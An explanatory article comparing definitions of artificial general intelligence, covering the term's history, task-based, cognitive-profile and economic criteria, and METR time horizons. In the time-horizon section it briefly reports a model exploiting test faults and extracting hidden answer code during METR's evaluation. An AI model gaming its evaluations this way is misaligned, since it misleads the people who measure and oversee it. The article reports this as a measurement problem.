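# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: task-based, economic and consciousness-based criteria

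## Where the term comes from and what its definitions leave open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do most or all of the mental tasks people do, at least as well as they do them. The name distinguishes such a system from narrow AI, which is built for a single job such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their stated aim, and the term now appears in forecasts, contracts and government strategies, but it has no agreed definition. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives the common meaning as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", and notes that definitions vary.

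The variation has become a practical problem, because people who know the field well disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to feel that "we are now in the AGI era". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, replied that he would be amazed if the model matched all human cognitive capabilities, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, as George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in another two or three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's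 Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

There is much less dispute about what the strongest systems of December 2026 can do. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the best models can also work alone for days on projects that span several occupations. But it also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months. Researchers call such systems jagged, meaning that they are very strong at some abilities and weak at others.

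Systems that are strong at some tasks and weak at others can qualify as AGI under one definition but not another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper judged this claim against six families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was confirmed only under the performance-based family, and not under those based on capability levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic family without data on the work that machines had replaced, and the sixth family rejects the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and newer systems have since overtaken those assessed, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight,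 though the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training and the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will come, even when they use the same definition.

### From a paper on weapons to a company mission

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take the place of a human mind at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations". His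 examples include managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. These systems did not have to resemble the brain, and they had to be "conscious" only if the job required it. It mattered to Gubrud that they could replace people, because a fully automatic war machine, unlike people, would not get tired or resist being herded into senseless wars.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reproduces Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military". This omission broadens the definition to cover human activity in general.

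Hardly anyone noticed the 1997 paper, and the research community learned the term from another source. Burnell and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, write that Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers the year as "2002 or so". He thought the book's provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions and chose the one from Legg, a former employee.

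Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the phrase that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing, partly because it implied that existing systems were weak. That seemed unfair to a chess program as good as IBM's Deep Blue. The phrase also already had a meaning in philosophy, from John Searle, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new name avoided that question, although the book's description of AGI includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Goertzel liked that the name recalled the g factor, the common element that psychologists infer from people's scores on different mental tests. He also acknowledged that the name had weaknesses, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody is clear what intelligence means. Legg had helped to collect more than seventy definitions of intelligence.

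The lack of a precise definition mattered little while only a small group used the term AGI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue and an attempt to return the field to its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a put-down of everyone with narrower aims. On either reading, the term named a direction for research, so it didn't need a test for whether a machine had achieved AGI.

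Companies then adopted AGI as a goal. In August 2010 Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, told a San Francisco audience that he would discuss approaches to building AGI, according to a profile carried by SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018, using paid work as the measure, and METR lists xAI and DeepSeek among the other companies trying to build AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls company definitions "political instruments", a description that has at least some support because each company defines its own target without needing outside approval.

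Meanwhile, definitions of AGI came to cover fewer tasks. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* traces the change from any task a person can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to any task a person can do at a computer, and then to only the economically valuable computer tasks. The article misdates the term to the mid-twentieth century, but Mitchell gives a similar account of the first step. She attributes it to robots continuing to fail at simple manipulation while software advanced rapidly. A system that can only do computer tasks could therefore count as AGI under a recent definition but fall well short of Gubrud's, which extends to mines and factories.

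### Generality and performance

The phrase "general intelligence" covers two different quantities, generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does a given task compared with people. A pocket calculator has superhuman performance at arithmetic but almost no generality, because it can do nothing else. Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task a user could describe. As early as 2010, Goertzel offered a formal definition that separated generality from degree of intelligence, and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework grades systems on both generality and performance.

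Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has already arrived is about how well a general system must perform to count. Agüera y Arcas sets a low bar. He argues that predicting the next word of a text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can take on an open-ended set of requests. Musser points out that people do not work this way, since brain damage can destroy someone's speech and leave their mathematics or chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate abilities so cleanly. Even if he is right, his argument shows only that these systems are broad, and anyone who hopes or fears that AGI will do a lawyer's job also needs to know how well it performs. Burnell and colleagues accordingly require a system to be both highly general and highly capable.

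Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now make the opposite mistake and say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a system far beyond any human. Goertzel and his fellow pioneers expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but they thought of that level as an arbitrary point along the way.

A single tool that performs well on a narrow range of tasks is easier to rule out as AGI than a bundle of such tools. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting a definition based on task range and still lack whatever the definition was meant to capture. Counting the tasks a system can do does not show whether it has a separate method for each or can learn a new one unaided, which is one reason some researchers prefer to measure learning.

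### Five criteria

Most definitions use one of five criteria or a mixture of them. Under a task-coverage definition, a system is AGI if it matches people on most, or all, of a range of tasks. Under a cognitive-profile definition, abilities such as memory, reasoning and perception are scored separately against human scores, and a system is AGI if it has no serious gap. Under a skill-acquisition definition, a system is AGI if it learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do. An economic-substitution definition requires that a system can do, or actually does, most of the work people are paid to do. A consciousness-based definition requires subjective experience or self-awareness, whatever the system can do.

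### The choices behind every definition

Choosing a criterion still leaves much of the definition open. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, under what conditions and with which tools. Aguilera Briones calls such details hidden parameters and thinks they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. Operationalization, which means turning a definition into tests with a stated pass mark, consists mostly of specifying these parameters.

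- Which people? *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. That may be fatal to a mathematical theory of AGI, but a contract or a test can simply name its human baseline, the group of people with whom it compares the system. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
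- Which tasks? Following the plot of a novel for pleasure is a cognitive task, but it is nobody's job, so it counts under Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks" and drops out under OpenAI's charter.
- How many of them? Walsh promised to eat his hat if Astra did not fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. One such failure sinks a claim to match people at everything and hardly touches a claim to match them at most things. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage gave an actual number: eight out of ten listed tasks.
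- At what level? Sarma and colleagues list one definition that compares machines with "a typical human" in most professions and another that compares them with the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- How reliably? 虎嗅网 puts the time that GPT-6 Astra can work independently at about 12 hours if success half the time is enough, and at 70 minutes if the requirement is 80%.
- With which tools? The harness is the software around a model, such as its memory, tools and instructions. On one test of adapting to unfamiliar environments Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).
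- At what cost? OpenAI's earlier model o3 needed about $30 for each visual puzzle in one test when it ran in an efficient mode, and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, Science News reported in 2025. A buyer comparing the model with a human worker would want to know which.
- Does physical work count? The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. METR's own working definition covers only non-physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to Hassabis's phrase "pretty much any cognitive task" on the ground that it leaves out abilities such as locomotion.
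- Capability or actual use? A system may exist inside the company that built it long before it changes anyone's job. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

The answers interact, and a modest change in one can reverse the result. A system might outscore 60% of the baseline group on every ability tested, fail one assignment in five and cost twice as much as an employee. It would count as AGI if the pass mark were the median adult and neither reliability nor price mattered, but not if it were compared with leading professionals. Under a definition based on work actually replaced, it might never become AGI, because few employers would pay for it. Checking a claim therefore requires the answers of the person making it. AGI Society found that, as of September 2026, neither Brockman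 nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who declared that AGI had arrived, had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

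## Judging a system by the range of tasks it can do

To apply a task-coverage definition, an assessor has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, how well it must score against them, and what share of the tasks it must pass. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, the best-known attempt to set out these choices, specifies the people and the scores but leaves the tasks and the required share open.

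### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) examines nine existing definitions, from the Turing test (can a machine pass for a person in a typed conversation?) to OpenAI's charter. It uses the comparison to propose six principles that any definition of AGI should satisfy.

- A definition should concern capabilities, not processes. It asks what a system can do, so the system need not think as people do or be conscious.
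- It should measure both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognition means knowing and controlling one's own thinking, and the authors include under it the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help.
- It should concern potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job qualifies even if law, cost or public opposition keeps it out of the workplace.
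- The test tasks should have ecological validity, which means that they resemble things people value in real life, including things of social or artistic value that are hard to score automatically.
- It should describe a path with several levels, not a single finishing line. The model here is the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

"Levels of AGI" grades performance on six levels and applies them separately to narrow and general systems. Its example ratings, which are approximate and date from September 2023, place no general system above level 1.

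| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowdsourced human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
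| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Levels of AGI" calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. It suggests that level 2, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people have meant by AGI, while OpenAI's charter better fits level 4, "Exceptional AGI" (named "Virtuoso" before the paper was revised). Two people can therefore use the framework and agree on every test result but still disagree about whether AGI exists yet, because one means level 2 and the other level 4.

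From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. An assessor would compare a system's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. An accountant may be at the median of skilled accountants, but few accountants are also at the median of skilled translators and programmers. "Human-level" in this framework therefore refers to the combined abilities of many specialists, and hardly any individual would rate as a Competent AGI, although Morris and colleagues accept that individual people are generally intelligent.

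"Levels of AGI" assigns a system a level if it reaches that level on "most" cognitive tasks. The system may do much better on some tasks, and the paper recommends that developers publish the full mix of levels alongside each model. It doesn't specify the test's tasks or the percentage a system must pass. It says that passing the majority of the benchmark would be enough "for practical purposes", but it also predicts that the eventual pass mark will be very high, though probably below 100%. It adds that showing a system is *not* an AGI only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is close to requiring success on all tasks, which is hard to reconcile with requiring it on most.

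### A worked example

Suppose an assessor draws up ten tasks and tests an invented system on each, with the following results.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Sit a university mathematics exam | 99 |
| Write a short program from a description | 97 |
| Summarise a long report | 95 |
| Translate a contract | 91 |
| Draft a solicitor's letter | 78 |
| Explain a diagnosis to a patient in writing | 66 |
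| Plan a trip within a budget | 55 |
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | 41 |
| Learn an unfamiliar board game from its rules | 34 |
| Recognise when to ask for help | 22 |

A system that reaches the 50th percentile on seven of ten tasks is a Competent AGI if "most" tasks means at least six, but not if it means at least nine. What Morris and colleagues wrote supports both readings.

The other choices can change the result just as much. If the comparison is with all adults instead of skilled ones, the system's scores on the letter and the diagnosis rise sharply, because most adults cannot do these tasks. The system would then reach the 90th percentile on six tasks, which would raise it one level to Expert under the six-out-of-ten rule. The assessor could also split the programming task into four by language. If the system passed all four, its score would rise from 70% to 77% (ten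 out of thirteen). Splitting the film task instead into four kinds of story, all failed, would lower the score from 70% to 54%. The share of tasks passed therefore means little unless the assessor decides in advance how to divide and weight the tasks.

Some tasks may also be compulsory. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality but don't settle whether a system must always pass tests of them. If it must, the invented system fails whatever share of tasks is required, because it scores below the median at both learning a new game and knowing when to ask for help.

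### The case that AGI is already here

People who think AGI has arrived usually require only modest performance and emphasize the range of tasks a system can do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in 2023, when the best systems were far weaker than today's, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models were already general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they accept (text, images, sound), the languages they use, and their "instructability". Instructability means that a user can describe a new task, or show a few examples of it, and the model will attempt it without further training, whereas earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned for.

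Agüera y Arcas and Norvig knew that these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but compared them to ENIAC. That 1945 machine was slow and unreliable by later standards, yet people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They thought that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but reply that a model does not yet perform well enough if it can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct. They place the 2023 claim at their "Emerging" level, which seems right. ENIAC is a good precedent for calling a weak machine the first of its kind, but that label did not imply that ENIAC could do a modern computer's work. Marcus also rejected the claim at the time, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

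In 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger form of the argument in a comment in the journal Nature. They start from the premise that a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They propose three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single decisive test, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and his colleagues think language models have already met the first two tiers, and that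 this is more than anyone asks of a person before crediting them with general intelligence.

Much of the comment responds to objections. Some critics object that models state falsehoods with confidence, and the comment replies that people have false memories and cognitive biases too. Others object that models lack a model of the world, and it replies that having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. The comment concedes that models do not set their own goals, but compares such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while speaking only when consulted. It also argues that needing far more examples than a child does not count against a model's ability, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is still as good as one who took a single year.

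Several philosophers found these answers unconvincing. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin objected to the definition itself. He argued that an enormous look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could do any typed task without being at all intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist of producing the right output. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already rejected this kind of objection. They held that a well-constructed test should be sufficient, and that if it isn't, the remedy is a better test rather than a rule about how to build the machine. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because a test can guard against stored answers by using unpublished tasks. Such a test cannot show that the system understands what it is doing, but a definition based on task coverage does not require understanding.

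Will Conner's objection has more practical force. He suggested that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and he thought the Delphi comparison did not rule this out. An oracle can answer questions about running a shop, but running the shop for four months also means noticing problems that nobody has asked about. If "almost all cognitive tasks" includes such work, the test has to cover initiative too.

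The evidence that Chen and colleagues offer also falls short of their opening definition, which requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Chen, quoted by Johnson, concludes that insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. But no individual can do almost all of those tasks, so comparing a model with one person is much more lenient than the definition. Olympiad medals don't show that a model meets the definition either, since a system with uneven abilities can win them and still fail at easier tasks. Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models deserve the word "intelligent" by the standards people apply to each other, but they give less support to the claim that the models cover nearly the whole range of human tasks.

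### Stricter standards

Demis Hassabis's phrase "pretty much any cognitive task" suggests that a system must be able to do essentially everything the human mind can do. A single failure would show that a system doesn't meet this standard, but showing that it does is much harder. Morris and colleagues point out that nobody can list every task a general system might perform, so no finite number of passed tests proves that it can do them all.

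Marcus and Brundage avoided the problem by naming their tasks. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet in December 2024 on whether AI could do at least eight of ten things by the end of 2027. They sort the tasks by the human ability that each demands:

- Four are things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; doing the same for a new novel; writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
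- Two call for expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four reach the limits of the most proficient people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

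If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it does not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the outcome. The tasks need not all be done by exactly the same system, but ten separate systems would not count. A task can count before anyone has done it if the judges think it feasible at a modest cost, which the two men set at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

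The pass mark of eight is demanding because a system that did everything asked of ordinary adults and experts would pass only six tasks, and would still need two from the group that almost no human could manage. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude is an obvious candidate for the discovery task, though a mathematician worked on it alongside the model and the bet allows only "little or no human involvement". One reader commented under the bet that prize-winning books and discoveries verge on superintelligence and go well beyond AGI.

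The bet is lenient in another respect. A system could fail both the film and novel tasks and still meet the bet's threshold by passing the other eight, even though most adults can follow a film. Ruling that out would mean requiring a pass on every ordinary task and allowing failures only among the hard ones. Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight passes would be "strong evidence" of generality, which is more cautious than treating them as a definition.

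### How reliably a system must succeed

The Marcus-Brundage list uses the words "reliably" and "without hallucinating" several times but doesn't attach numbers to them. The most widely used way to put numbers on reliability is METR's, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI agents on the same tasks, normally six times each. It then estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. People often misread both figures as the length of time an AI can work on its own.

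The curve behind these figures gives an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two numbers give a *b* of about 0.8. If the same curve held for much shorter tasks, GPT-5 would have been 95% reliable only on tasks of under four minutes, and 99% reliable only on those of about half a minute.

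These last two figures show how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but they are extrapolations. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. The curve also fits some task lengths badly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

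Other models besides GPT-5 also show a gap between the two horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. Blockchain News, a second-hand source, reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model from 2026. If the same ratio held, its 50% horizon would be about 15 hours. The day METR added an early version of Mythos to its published results, it also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

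By then the test was almost too easy to measure the strongest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

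The human completion times used for comparison are uncertain too. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. These adjustments hardly changed the rate at which horizons double. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single estimate, and a pass mark such as "an 80% horizon of eight hours" should come with a rule for borderline results.

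In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate can therefore mean that a system does half the tasks reliably and cannot do the others at all. To measure task coverage, an assessor needs to run each task several times and count it as passed only if the system exceeds a stated success rate. It would be fair to hold the people in the comparison to the same rate, since experts also fail.

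METR's tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also tidier than most work because they come with complete instructions and a computer can check the answers. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

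Data from inside companies also suggest that a task list made up only of things a computer can mark will probably make current systems look more general than they are. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Ratios that large probably reflect differences in what each company measured as well as real weakness. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, all of them fell short of its standard for an employee, including the two strongest on its general index.

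### Whether physical tasks count

Most recent definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues do so because robots lag behind software and because most of the definitions they examined concern cognitive tasks. They say physical ability would make a system more general, and they allow that a body may be necessary for learning some things about the world. Marcus's earlier list of tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage left it out of their bet so that the outcome would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

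Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body for intelligence is a bias that people apply only to AI. They write that most of us would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that the authors' own definition of general intelligence was based on what humans can do. Controlling one's movements is arguably a core human cognitive ability, so a bodiless alien might be intelligent and still not meet their definition. Conner added that Hawking had a body and acted in the world throughout his life, and that people who think embodiment matters usually care about learning from feedback, not about having limbs.

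Story is right about the wording. The Hawking example shows that someone can be highly intelligent while moving very little, which is a good reason to keep movement out of a definition of *intelligence*. It doesn't show that a system that cannot move can do almost all human tasks, which is what a task-coverage definition requires. The simplest fix is to write "non-physical tasks" and accept a narrower definition. Borderline cases will still need a ruling. Directing a robot by remote control and judging from a video whether a wall is straight are both cognitive work about physical things, so if the list specifies only "cognitive" tasks, the parties will be left to argue afterwards about whether these count.

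### Changing the list afterwards

People who claim that AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, meaning that sceptics replace each test a system passes with a harder one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a mild version of this charge in 2023. They thought critics did useful work by devising tests that current models failed, but advised them to wait a few weeks before calling AI hype, since newer models kept passing. The Turing test is the standard example of a goalpost that moved. Erika Johnson reports that in a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people, and the result persuaded few sceptics that AGI had arrived.

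Sceptics can reply that a test may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test as a criterion because it often shows how easy people are to fool, a weakness that researchers had noticed by the 1960s. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that a test can mislead. They write that a person who passes a law exam can usually do much else that a lawyer does, whereas developers may have tuned a model narrowly to the exam's type of question. Replacing a test that measures the wrong thing is a correction, and it is unfair only if the new test demands something that nobody had claimed or asked for before.

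The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) makes the same accusation against the claim that AGI is "already here", calling it a maze of "hype and moving goalposts". The criticism has some merit, because definitions have become easier to meet as well as harder. Gubrud's AGI could run a mine, while many later definitions cover only work done on a computer.

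Some revision of a task list is unavoidable, because a fixed public list becomes a less reliable test once developers train on it. Morris and colleagues therefore want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Even Marcus and Brundage amended their list after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof-translation task. They limited it to proofs that rest on material already in computer-readable libraries, or only a short step beyond it, and set the pass mark at 20 papers out of 20. They published the change beside the original wording, so readers can judge whether it made the task easier.

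METR's practice is a useful model for keeping a task list current. When METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 earlier models on the new set and reported that the results generally fell within the old margins of error. It also kept the earlier series available. A contract or forecast could likewise require whoever changes the tasks to score the old systems on the new list, and could require that claims made before the change be judged by the list in force at the time.

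## Scoring a system's cognitive abilities against people's

A list of tasks shows what a system can do, but rarely why it fails a task. A system that cannot follow a film may have trouble seeing it, hearing it or remembering how it began. Psychologists try to separate such causes in people by measuring memory, perception and other abilities one at a time. A cognitive-profile definition of AGI applies the same method to machines.

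*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) works this approach out in the most detail. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", that is, in the range of its abilities and how good it is at them. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the definition.

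### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating a string of digits are usually also good at repeating a string of words, psychologists infer that both tests draw on one underlying ability. A century of such work has produced a three-level hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as scanning a page for a symbol at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in McGrew's version of the theory.

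Hendrycks and colleagues reduced these to ten abilities worth ten points each. They left out touch and bodily movement to measure the mind rather than its sensors or muscles. They also split long-term memory, a single broad ability in older versions of the theory, into storing information and retrieving it. A system's AGI score is the sum of its points, and AGI means a score of 100%.

The table gives an example task for each ability, with the points awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

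| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
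| Long-term memory storage | Describe the main conflict in a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Highlight every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

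GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57, or 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues published task descriptions with examples instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two graders may arrive at different scores, so a contract that relied on the score would have to name the grader.

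A perfect score is also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% represents a person who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a college degree. An adult who has been deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. The score would therefore be a poor test of whether a particular human being is intelligent, though it sets a demanding standard for machines.

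### What GPT-5 could and could not do

GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Its scores also vary within the ten abilities. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned every point for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. In long-term memory retrieval, it earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One example question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought one.

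GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. At least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do, and this progress has little to do with better thinking.

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott explain the zero for memory storage in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). The models of 2025 stopped learning when their training ended, so each new session started from nothing. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of the other gaps, but thought this one needed a breakthrough. They call GPT-5 "roughly halfway to AGI", which is correct as a count of points, but more than half the work may have remained because ten points for memory storage may take much longer to earn than ten for hearing.

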